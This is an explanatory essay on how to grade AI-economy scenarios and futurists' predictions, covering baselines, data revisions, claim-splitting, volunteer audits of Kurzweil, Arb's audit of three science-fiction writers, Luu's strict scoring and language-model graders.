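| Dated narrative | Citrini's memo from 2028 | A list of claims and a limit on lateness | Each claim |
| Scenario set without probabilities | Five futures by the Centre for Future Generations | Indicators that tell the stories apart | Coverage and closest fit |
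| Conditional forecasts | Survey by Karger and colleagues | A verdict on AI progress | Forecasts for the scenario that occurred |
| Impact scale | Technological Richter Scale | Judges, a date and a voting rule | Probabilities for the ranked levels |

### Change since when, and by how much

"AI will shrink the workforce" can mean that the workforce will be smaller than today or smaller than it would have been without AI. The difference is large because the American population is ageing. In January 2025, 62.6% of adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected this share to fall to 61.5% by 2030 even if AI progress is slow. A prediction that it will fall from today's level will therefore probably be right, whatever effect AI has.

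The researchers estimated AI's contribution by comparing scenarios. The economists' median forecast for the participation rate in 2050 was 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. Across about 270 million adults, that gap of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too. A grader in 2050 will see only one participation rate, so they won't be able to calculate the gap.

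Summaries of forecasts often don't state what a change is measured against. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of modest, substantial and extreme change. According to the abstract, under substantial change "GDP rises by 8 percent" by 2030. If the economy grew by 2% a year without AI, it would be about 8% larger after four years, so the figure describes a substantial change only if it means 8% on top of that growth.

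The grader must also decide how small a change counts as no change. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest change the published rate can show. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected 5% unemployment in 2030 under slow progress and 6% under rapid progress. The Centre for Future Generations set its threshold for job loss at 5 points. All three describe rising unemployment, but if "about the same" means within one point, only the Centre's clearly counts as a rise.

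The choice of threshold matters less for extreme forecasts. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports estimates that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Almost any official statistic could distinguish between these extremes, but very few could detect an effect as small as 0.1%.

### Revised figures and rival series

Statistical agencies revise their published figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised this to 4.9%, mainly because new data showed higher output. A grader who had defined a "boom quarter" as growth of at least 4% would have reached opposite verdicts a few weeks apart.

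Revisions can also affect several claims at once. In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Together with one new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year and doubled Brynjolfsson's lead over the 1.8% line. The Bureau takes most of its data on hours from its survey of employers' payrolls. If a scenario predicts fewer jobs and higher productivity, a downward revision to payrolls makes both claims look better, so a grader shouldn't count them as two independent successes.

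Estimates of past growth also change, which moves the baseline. Gordon's figure for productivity growth in the 2010s was 1.1% a year, but Syverson (2026) puts it at about 1.5%. Later revisions or different start dates could explain the gap. With the higher figure, Brynjolfsson needed the growth rate to rise by only a fifth. The simplest rule is to name the data release that will settle the claim, or to save a copy of the data on the day the scenario is published and use that copy for the baseline.

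The choice of series can matter more than revisions. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 8.9% in corporations outside finance and fell by 0.5% in manufacturing. In non-farm business, it grew 4.9% at an annual rate but 2.4% compared with a year earlier. An author who had written only "productivity will surge" could cite the 8.9% rise, and a critic could cite the 0.5% fall.

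Some economists prefer to adjust the official figures. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, contrasts the official growth rate of 1.8% for the last quarter of 2025 with 0.2% over the year in a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. That series removes the effect of working people and machines harder, so it is probably a better guide to lasting change. Part of the gap may arise because one figure covers a quarter and the other a year.

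RAND recommends looking at total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together. A temporary surge in investment, such as a data-centre boom, can raise labour productivity without any improvement in innovation.

Official statistics might also miss part of a strange economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan promises to count output that the statistics leave out, such as things that AI systems build in outer space. This is fairer to Karnofsky, but it gives Caplan more discretion to judge a bet he is part of. MacAskill and Moll chose the official series and accepted that it might miss something.

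A scenario should also name its country, since the verdict can depend on the country, as it did for the Long Boom. Many AI scenarios follow American companies and then describe what happens to "workers" or "the economy" in general.

### Why "AI raised unemployment" is harder to settle

Anyone can confirm a rise in unemployment of two percentage points from two published figures. To confirm that AI caused the rise, a grader also needs to know what unemployment would have been without AI, which no agency publishes.

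In 2026, researchers disagreed even about smaller claims. In August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had revised their study with more data. They found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations had widened from 13% in the earlier version to 19%. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on young workers and a few narrow occupations but describe the overall effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed".

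Wages alone don't show whether companies need fewer people, because they can hold steady or rise even as hiring falls. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davis, who found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 while wages there have not fallen. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had found rising wages in exposed jobs, which would happen if companies kept their experienced staff and hired fewer beginners.

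Even if everyone accepted the 19%, it would still be a gap between groups of workers, which could widen because the other groups did well. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may also take a different job or go back to university, in which case the unemployment rate doesn't rise. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results raise a further doubt, since the decline there did not correspond to which companies had adopted AI.

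The same problem affects the productivity bet, whose terms don't mention AI, so Brynjolfsson could win even if generative AI contributed little. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Brynjolfsson saw an AI take-off in the data, whereas Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". The Federal Reserve economists think most of the pickup in productivity began before generative AI spread. Daniel Rock, another business partner of Brynjolfsson's, expects him to win but believes the statistics so far reflect the machine learning of the 2010s.

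The Centre for Future Generations defined job loss as a rise in American unemployment of at least 5 points, compared with a baseline, "due to AI". The definition gives a country and a size, but someone still has to choose the baseline and judge whether AI caused the rise. A grader can avoid judging the cause by scoring only the rise. If the scenario is mainly a claim about the cause, the grader should appoint a panel of economists in advance and decide how many of them must agree. A simpler option is to track a fixed comparison, such as young workers' employment in exposed and unexposed occupations, and report the result as a gap between the two groups rather than an effect of AI.

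### Choosing indicators in advance

A scenario without numbers is easier to grade if someone decides beforehand which statistics would look different were it coming true. In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described a way to do this that resembles the RAND and Metaculus method. Analysts combine a crowd's forecasts of such statistics into an index that shows which scenario the world seems to be approaching.

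The Centre for Future Generations drew curves for two indicators in each of its futures. One indicator is the computing power of the year's largest training run, which starts out growing 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. After one year, the two curves would differ by a factor of only 1.4, a small gap for a quantity that outsiders often have to estimate.

The other indicator is a score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI scored 0.75 in 2024, and the Centre generally has the score rising by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in its gradual futures and by 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones. This indicator separates the futures sooner than the first, but the Centre expects it to stop being informative at a score of about 1.7. Neither indicator measures the economy. The Centre considered using job loss and the number of AI users to define its futures, but dropped both because it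 saw them as consequences of factors such as how capable AI becomes.

The Chicago Fed survey can help fill this gap, because it shows which economic indicators experts expect to differ between scenarios. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2030:

| Indicator (United States) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
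| Labour productivity growth per year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

Unemployment would be a poor choice, since an ordinary recession could easily move it by more than a percentage point. The last two rows, AI's electricity use and assisted work hours, separate the scenarios much better. For assisted work hours, a grader could put the borders halfway between the forecasts, at about 10% and 19%. But these two quantities also have the weakest data. The government has counted the unemployed every month for decades, while the survey's starting values for both quantities were only estimates. Both also measure how much people use AI, which may be weak evidence of whether it has made them richer or put them out of work.

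A grader who uses several indicators should write down the exact source for each, because two sources may measure the same indicator differently. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the workers' share of non-farm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 and close to the economists' forecast for rapid progress. But the survey's starting value for 2025 was 55.5%. A drop of almost three points in so short a time would be remarkable, so the grader should check that the two figures measure the same thing before concluding that the share has neared the rapid-progress forecast four years early.

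## Splitting a narrative into claims and grading them

A grader who has settled on the data still needs a list of claims, and different people can draw up very different lists from the same text. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, has a chapter about life in 2009 with 63 paragraphs of predictions. Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions for that year and judged 102 of them (94%) correct or "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 and gave the same grades to 127 of them (86%). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the chapter into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that only 42% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true".

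### What counts as a claim

Armstrong told his volunteers that a prediction is "something that allows you to make a profit". Someone who believed the prediction in 1999 should have been able to do better in life than someone who didn't. This rules out prophecies that only make sense afterwards, such as "Two mighty towers will fall", which could equally describe the attacks of September 11 or the decline of two institutions.

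The profit test also rules out statements that were already true when written. Kurzweil's chapter on 2019 states that "it is now fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, which scientists had long known. When volunteers later graded the chapter, they answered "cannot decide" more often for this statement than for any other. AI scenarios contain many such statements because they often begin with what companies are already doing.

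Graders disagree about whether to score claims that something "may" happen. The software engineer Dan Luu, who graded a number of well-known futurists in 2022, leaves such claims out as unfalsifiable. Luu objects that Arb Research, in its audit of three science-fiction writers, gave full marks to a prediction that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". One reader replied that Luu was criticising futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade the ones who hedged, but conceded that "may" is worse for a track record than a confident claim or a probability. A reasonable compromise is to list the "may" claims separately and record which events happened, but keep them out of the hit rate.

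Missing dates are harder because the grader has to supply them. *How We're Predicting AI* gives each loosely worded prediction about the arrival of AI a single "median AI" date so that the predictions can be compared. Such a date is partly the grader's opinion. In a dated narrative, the neighbouring events usually suggest a date, and the grader should check whether moving it by a year would change the verdict.

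Authors can avoid the problem by stating predictions in fixed forms. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and grades it every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains that each date takes the form "by", "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. Some predictions combine "no earlier than" and "by" to set a window. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens before the date, so the "nothing changes" baseline would also be correct.

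### Where to split

Suppose a paragraph makes six independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all six come true is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so a grader who tests whether the whole story happened will probably mark the paragraph wrong. A grader who scores the claims separately to measure their reliability should expect a hit rate of 80%.

Armstrong tried out his method on ten randomly chosen paragraphs of Kurzweil's and judged five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. A reader who required every part of a paragraph to be right gave the same ten an accuracy of only 10–20%, but thought grading them sentence by sentence would have raised the score.

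People disagree about whether to split a sentence at a conjunction. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads, "though, are still predominantly conventional". One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, then wondered why Kurzweil should get a point for the second. Some commenters on Armstrong's results argued that "A, though B" makes two separate claims. Others thought B only clarified A, since roads that are intelligent mainly over long distances are presumably conventional elsewhere.

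The simplest solution is to split the sentence and grade the baseline on both parts too. A "nothing changes" baseline also predicts conventional local roads, so Kurzweil gets a hit on that part but shows no skill. The same applies to the claim about plumbers in a scenario where AI replaces most junior programmers but plumbers keep their jobs.

"A, because B" also needs a verdict on the cause, like the invented claim that companies will hire fewer graduates because of AI.

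Splitting a narrative into claims can also favour its author if the grader does it after the outcome is known. Suppose a narrative makes four statements, and the last three depend on the first. If the first comes true, the grader may count four successes, but if it fails, the grader may count all four as one mistake.

### Claims that rest on the same trend

If all six claims in the invented paragraph depend on a single trend with an 80% chance of continuing, they will all come true if it continues and all fail if it doesn't. The expected hit rate is still 80%, but grading all six claims would reveal little more about the author than grading one.

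A commenter on Armstrong's audit made this point about Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. An author could make one prediction that it will continue, or separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and so on. The author could even make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and almost all of them would be right or wrong together.

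A formula from statistics gives the number of independent claims that would provide about as much information as *n* correlated claims: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is their average correlation with each other. Twenty claims with an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones.

In a typical AI-economy scenario, fewer junior jobs, lower wages for beginners and higher profits could all follow from one assumption about how capable AI becomes. Nobody can measure the correlation between the claims in a single scenario, but a grader can group them by the trend they depend on and report a score for each group.

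### The volunteer audits of Kurzweil

Armstrong recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit to grade the 2009 predictions. Eighteen signed up, and nine of them submitted grades. Each volunteer received the 172 statements in a different random order and could grade as many as they liked on a five-point scale: 1 for true, 2 for weakly true, 3 for cannot decide, 4 for weakly false and 5 for false. The nine graded between 10 and all 172 statements each, producing 531 grades in total, or about three per statement.

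Armstrong's instructions gave Kurzweil a two-year grace period, until the end of 2011, because Armstrong felt that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. Statements applied to the United States unless they named another place. The volunteers had to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. They had to grade each statement separately. If someone predicts a terrorist attack on a certain day and then predicts that it will kill 4,006 people, a wrong death toll makes only the second statement false. They were not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would count as true.

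A second group graded the same predictions through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good deeds. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, and their instructions left out the rule about grading each statement by itself. They graded much more harshly, as the table shows. Their choice of statements can't explain the lower score, because they covered 171 of the 172. They may have been stricter, or without the rule they may have let one failed prediction lower the grades of nearby ones.

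In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements from Kurzweil's chapter on 2019. This time 34 people returned grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. Slashdot lists the totals: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Grades | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
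| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

The second audit had no grace period, so a statement had to be true in 2019, and Armstrong asked the volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but seemed to come true a few months later because of the pandemic. With two years' grace he would have got credit for both predictions, although the pandemic had nothing to do with his reasoning.

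The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. All five were about virtual reality and lifelike remote communication, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images, so counting them as five misses comes close to counting one mistake five times.

The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was about society and the economy: "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue". Armstrong defended it as less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. Even so, someone who simply predicted no change would also have been right. Other economic statements were too vague to grade with much confidence. One volunteer couldn't work out what Kurzweil meant when he wrote that it would not always be clear who was "productively" engaged.

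The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". They were almost as divided about whether electronic devices had "fully" replaced spinning disks, a claim Armstrong considered plainly false. The facts were easy to find in both cases, and much of the disagreement was probably about how to interpret "rarely" and "fully".

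### Adding up grades and averaging them

Slashdot reported that the volunteers had "categorized just 12% of Kurzweil's predictions as true". That figure is the share of all grades that were "true", and Luu objects that it is not the share of predictions that were true. Suppose ten people each grade ten claims, and 10 of their 100 grades are "true". All ten people may have graded the same claim "true", in which case 10% of the claims came true. Or each claim may have received only one "true" grade, in which case it would be odd to call any of them true.

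Luu prefers to average the grades for each claim and round to the nearest point on the scale. Only 3 of the 105 claims then count as "true", and 32 as "false".

*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, tried several rules on the same data:

| A claim counts as "true" if | Claims out of 105 |
|---|---|
| its average grade is below 1.5 | 3 |
| its median grade is "true" | 6 |
| its average grade is below 2 | 8 |
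| "true" is its most common grade | 14 |

Luu is right that the 12% doesn't measure what most readers think it does. But his own rule of rounding the average grade is very strict, because a few dissenters can change the result even when a large majority agrees. If eight people grade a claim 1 and two grade it 5, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also makes "false" less common, since 52% of the individual grades were "false" but only 30% of the claims round to it. Using the most common grade instead can hide widespread disagreement. For a claim about cochlear implants, the most common grade was "true", although many volunteers answered "weakly false" or "false" and the average was about 2.5.

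Luu also argues that the totals are close to meaningless because people skipped statements. That argument is much less convincing for the 2019 audit, because the 24 people who graded every statement supplied more than four-fifths of the grades, and leaving out four people who had skipped some barely changed the totals. The reply left out nine people and got the same counts for every rule.

For 2009 he has a stronger case. Because the order was random, the totals should still give a fair picture of the whole chapter, and Armstrong got nearly the same result when he weighted each volunteer equally. But three grades per statement are too few to settle whether any particular prediction came true.

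The median is probably the best default. It uses only the order of the grades, whereas an average assumes that the steps between them are equal. But the median still treats "cannot decide" as halfway between true and false, even though someone who picks it may just not know. A grader should therefore take "cannot decide" off the scale and count it separately.

### Measuring whether graders agree

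Armstrong measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each statement's grades, which is roughly how far they typically lie from their average. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders answered "true" and half "false". In the 2019 audit, the standard deviation averaged 0.97 and reached 1.7 for the statement about students.

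These figures can overstate graders' consistency, because people agree fairly often by chance when one grade is very common. Two people assigning grades at random, in the proportions of the 2019 audit, would agree about a third of the time.

A measure called weighted kappa corrects for this. It gives each pair of grades a penalty that grows with the distance between them. With squared distances, "true" against "weakly true" costs 1 and "true" against "false" costs 16. Then

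weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty for two grades of the same claim) / (average penalty for two grades paired at random).

The result is 1 if graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and can handle many graders who each skip some claims.

The published figures for 2019 allow a rough estimate. Two grades paired at random would have an average penalty of about 4.3. If the grades for every statement had a standard deviation of 0.97, the average penalty within statements would be about 1.9. The true average must be at least that high, because the most disputed statements raise it more than the least disputed ones lower it. The measure is therefore at most about 0.56. Researchers who classify texts often want 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions, so the audit gives much stronger support to the broad finding that most of the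 predictions failed than to the verdict on any disputed prediction.

Graders could agree perfectly and still be wrong, since they might all have missed the same fact. One commenter suggested showing volunteers Kurzweil's own arguments and counting how many grades the volunteers then changed. This would help separate mistakes about technology from disagreements about wording.

### Authors who grade themselves

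Kurzweil's score of 86% counts 115 predictions he calls entirely correct and 12 he calls "essentially correct", mostly because he expected them to come true within a year or two. He points out that his critics usually think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair reason to give late predictions some credit, but it can't explain why Armstrong's volunteers graded him so much lower, since they also allowed two extra years.

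The gap has more to do with how he interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counts the printer on the desk and notes that many devices contain more than one computer. He also marks "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers.

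His economic predictions show the same habit:

- Kurzweil predicted "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", despite occasional corrections, because of the knowledge content of products. He marks this correct because the American economy grew by 21% from 1999 to 2009. But his own table shows that output per person was lower in 2009 than in 2005, and he treats the worst recession since the 1930s as an occasional correction. He offers little evidence that knowledge caused the growth.
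- He predicted that economists would worry about falling prices and then quickly realise that they were a good thing. He admits that most economists did not come round, but still awards himself "partially correct" because he believes that falling prices for electronics really were good. The prediction was about what economists would think.
- He predicted that the greatest gains would continue to be in the stock market, and marks this "partially correct" because shares did better than bonds and property. In fact, American bonds returned far more than American shares over those years.

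A grader who split the first prediction into separate claims would mark the growth as true, debate whether it was "continuous", and leave the cause undecided. Kurzweil counts the whole sentence as one correct prediction. He still cited the 86% figure seven years later, when he told Fortune (2017) that anyone could find the 150-page analysis on Google.

Other authors have been stricter with themselves. Luu reports that the programmer Steve Yegge thought Luu's grades for him were too generous, but also describes a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10 when most commenters on a technology forum gave him 0 or 1. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By the 2026 edition it had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report publishes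 a justification for every verdict, so readers can regrade the whole list. Kurzweil published his reasons too, and without them nobody could have told how generous he had been.

### Hindsight and blind grading

Hindsight can make a vague prediction look better than it was, because the grader already knows which event to match it to. It can also make a correct prediction look obvious. One reader of the 2009 audit was unimpressed by Kurzweil's prediction about China's economic rise, because China was already the world's seventh-largest economy and growing quickly in 1999. Another replied that China could have stagnated as Japan had, and challenged the first reader to bet on the next ten years if it was so easy. The first reader expected China to keep growing but would not commit to an exact rate.

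What people expected at the time is very hard to reconstruct, because old web pages disappear and authors who were wrong about China have little reason to repeat their old forecasts. One reader remembered marking which predictions he agreed with in the margins of Kurzweil's book when he was in high school. Notes like these would be a better guide to what seemed obvious in 1999 than anyone's memory. For a new AI scenario, a grader can easily collect similar records by asking a few dozen people on publication day which claims they expect to come true.

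Blind grading would also help. Armstrong's volunteers knew that they were grading Kurzweil, and some probably had strong opinions about him. One person could instead split the text and write down how to read each claim, and others could then grade the claims without seeing the author's name. Graders who recognise a famous scenario will still know who wrote it, but blinding should work for most ordinary claims about jobs and wages.

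Graders may also tend to agree with whatever they read. Researchers can check for this by giving half of them a claim such as "AI tutors are widely used in schools" and the other half its opposite. If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second answer "true", at least some graders are agreeing with whichever version they were given.

### Language models as graders

Arb Research's audit took about eight person-weeks, so it would be useful if language models could do some of the work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, tested two OpenAI models on a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, one of the three writers Arb audited. The models had to find the predictions about technology and grade them as right, ambiguous or wrong.

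Finding the predictions was the less stable part. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17. In a run that Spicer considered typical, the model listed 15 predictions and the human list had 14, of which 10 matched. Spicer thinks the model missed two because it did not classify fertility as technology, and another two because it had merged them with similar predictions about space. Separating one claim from the next was therefore difficult for the model, as it is for people.

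The model gave 7 of the 10 matching predictions the same grade as the human graders did, so it reproduced both the prediction and its grade for only half of the original 14. Because Spicer had adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's grades closer to the human ones, the agreement would probably be lower on a new text. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

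RAND ran a larger test, though not of forecasts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using models to grade essays, biology answers and attempts to make AI systems misbehave. Giving the model a single complete rubric worked best, reducing its errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. The best models matched or beat a small group of non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost.

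Dev and colleagues split up the grading instructions, not the text, so their finding doesn't count against splitting a scenario into claims. It suggests giving the model one claim at a time with the full grading rules. They also warn that the order in which models see answers can affect their grades, and that models can favour their own writing. A grader should therefore avoid using the model that helped write the scenario.

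Hindsight can bias models as well as people, because a model trained on text published after the events may word an ambiguous claim to fit what happened. It is therefore safest to have a model extract the claims when the scenario is published. When a model grades those claims years later, people can grade a random sample of them too, and weighted kappa will show whether the model agrees with the human graders about as well as they agree with each other.

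## Partial credit, difficulty and the hit rates of futurists

Graders who agree on every verdict can still report very different hit rates, depending on how much credit they give a near miss. In 2007 Paul Crabtree graded the predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* and found about 80% of them at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. That figure could include predictions that got only a single detail right, so a grader who counted only fully correct predictions might have given Wells 70% or 20%.

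### Arb's audit of three science-fiction writers

Arb Research published its verdict on every prediction in its audit of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which makes it possible to compare the rules. Karnofsky (2022), then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* why he commissioned the audit. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics often replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future. He chose the three writers because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for accurate predictions, and Arb graded only their non-fiction.

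Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of that non-fiction, and found predictions by searching and reading the text. Contractors helped grade the predictions. Spicer, who reused the rubric, describes it as awarding two points for "unambiguously right", one for "ambiguous or near miss" and none for "unambiguously wrong".

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also got some dates wrong. One reader asked why Asimov had apparently expected, in 1990, that people would build permanent space cities within ten years. Most of the book containing that prediction was about the year 2000, but the prediction itself wasn't, so Arb reclassified it as unresolved.

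Karnofsky counted the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last three columns show the hit rate when a grader drops the ambiguous predictions, counts them as misses or gives them half credit.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Dropped | Misses | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 45% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 47% |
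| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 34% |

Karnofsky's percentages are the ones in the "dropped" column. They differ from Arb's because Arb gave ambiguous predictions half credit and Karnofsky left out the few predictions with shorter horizons. Arb also kept correcting its data after publication, and offered readers $5 for each cell they got it to change, so the counts vary slightly with the download date.

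Dropping the ambiguous predictions and giving them half credit lead to similar results here, but only because all three writers were fairly close to 50%. If *h* is the hit rate among the clear verdicts and *a* is the share of ambiguous ones, then

half-credit score = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × 50%.

Giving half credit for near misses pulls every record towards 50%, which raises the scores of bad forecasters and lowers those of good ones. Someone with no hits and ten near misses would score 50%.

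Arb's middle category also combines predictions that nobody can judge with predictions that clearly failed but came close. Dropping the first kind is reasonable, but a strict grader should count the second kind as misses. A grader who separated the two would give Asimov a hit rate between 35% and 44%.

Correct, ambiguous and wrong predictions aren't always easy to tell apart. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb's data listed this as correct until a reader objected. Arb then changed it to ambiguous, but the reader thought it was a complete miss.

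### Rating how difficult a prediction was

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it seemed to depart from conventional wisdom at the time:

1. common knowledge when the author wrote
2. the view that most experts held
3. a guess, but in line with existing trends
4. bolder than the trends suggested, or unusually specific
5. "prescient", because no existing trend pointed to it

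Of Heinlein's predictions that were rated difficult (level 4 or 5) and had a clear verdict, 1 was right and 16 were wrong. Some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that there would be no time travel.

Oddly, the other two writers did better on their difficult predictions than on their easier ones. Asimov was right on 48% of the difficult ones and 42% of the easier ones, and Clarke on 58% and 45%. Difficult predictions ought to fail more often, but each writer had fewer than 25 with a clear verdict, so the difference could be chance. Hindsight may also have affected the ratings, because the graders could know what had happened when they judged the difficulty, and hardly anyone would call a failed prediction "prescient".

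Karnofsky's strictest category contains only difficult predictions about technology that give a definite date. Asimov had 5 right, 1 wrong and 4 ambiguous, which Karnofsky gives as 83%. This is Asimov's most impressive figure but also one of the least stable, because it falls to 50% if the ambiguous predictions count as misses.

A poll on publication day would keep hindsight out of the difficulty ratings. Muehlhauser suggests that such a poll of broadly educated people could also serve as a baseline.

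Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Asimov was right on 73% of the first kind and 32% of the second. The figures were 51% and 40% for Clarke, and 41% and 19% for Heinlein. All three still did worse on the economy and culture if ambiguous predictions count as misses. It may be harder to foresee how people will use a technology than what it will be able to do, but Arb's graders may also have read the social predictions more strictly.

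### Luu's strict audit

Dan Luu's 2022 audit produced much lower scores. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. If a prediction joined several things with "and", all of them had to come true. Many of the futurists were too vague to score, but three were specific enough:

| | What Luu graded | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | 59 predictions from a list on Wikipedia | 7% |
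| Michio Kaku | Roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | 79 predictions from the start of *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |

Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this false because only the book-sized ones had arrived. The predictions that Kurzweil got right tended to be easy, such as the prediction that the world economy would keep growing.

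Some of the misses were closer than others. Kaku expected that cheap chips would give people smart homes, cars and televisions by 2020. Luu marked this wrong because Kaku implied that these products would be everywhere, but called it a fairly good directional prediction. Kaku also predicted that commodity prices would fall by 60% between 1997 and 2020, which would earn no directional credit because the index that Luu checked went up.

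Luu was lenient about the reasons given for predictions. Dixon predicted that software would always be full of bugs because programmers would have to keep rewriting it for new chips. Luu counted this as correct although he considered the explanation completely wrong. A grader who scored the cause separately, as with the invented claim about graduates, would have given Dixon one hit and one miss.

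Luu's grading of the programmer Steve Yegge is the clearest evidence of how much directional credit can raise a score. Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu found that 4.5 of them, or 50%, came true as written. Changing only the scoring rule, to give credit for getting the direction right, raised the score to between 7 and 8 out of nine, or 78% to 89%.

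Yegge beat the futurists by a wide margin even on the strict score. Luu thinks this is because Yegge knew the software industry very well, whereas the futurists had a superficial understanding of their subjects. This is plausible, but Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone who had predicted well, and acknowledges that choosing people this way can introduce bias.

Luu also includes the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his bets that had come due. Caplan mostly bets against extreme claims made by others. This takes good judgement, but a person who bets this way will rarely predict a major change, so a perfect record is weak evidence that he could write a good scenario.

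### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky concluded that the three science-fiction writers' record looked "fine". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky acknowledged that he had no quantitative benchmark for "fine" and that others might judge the same predictions differently.

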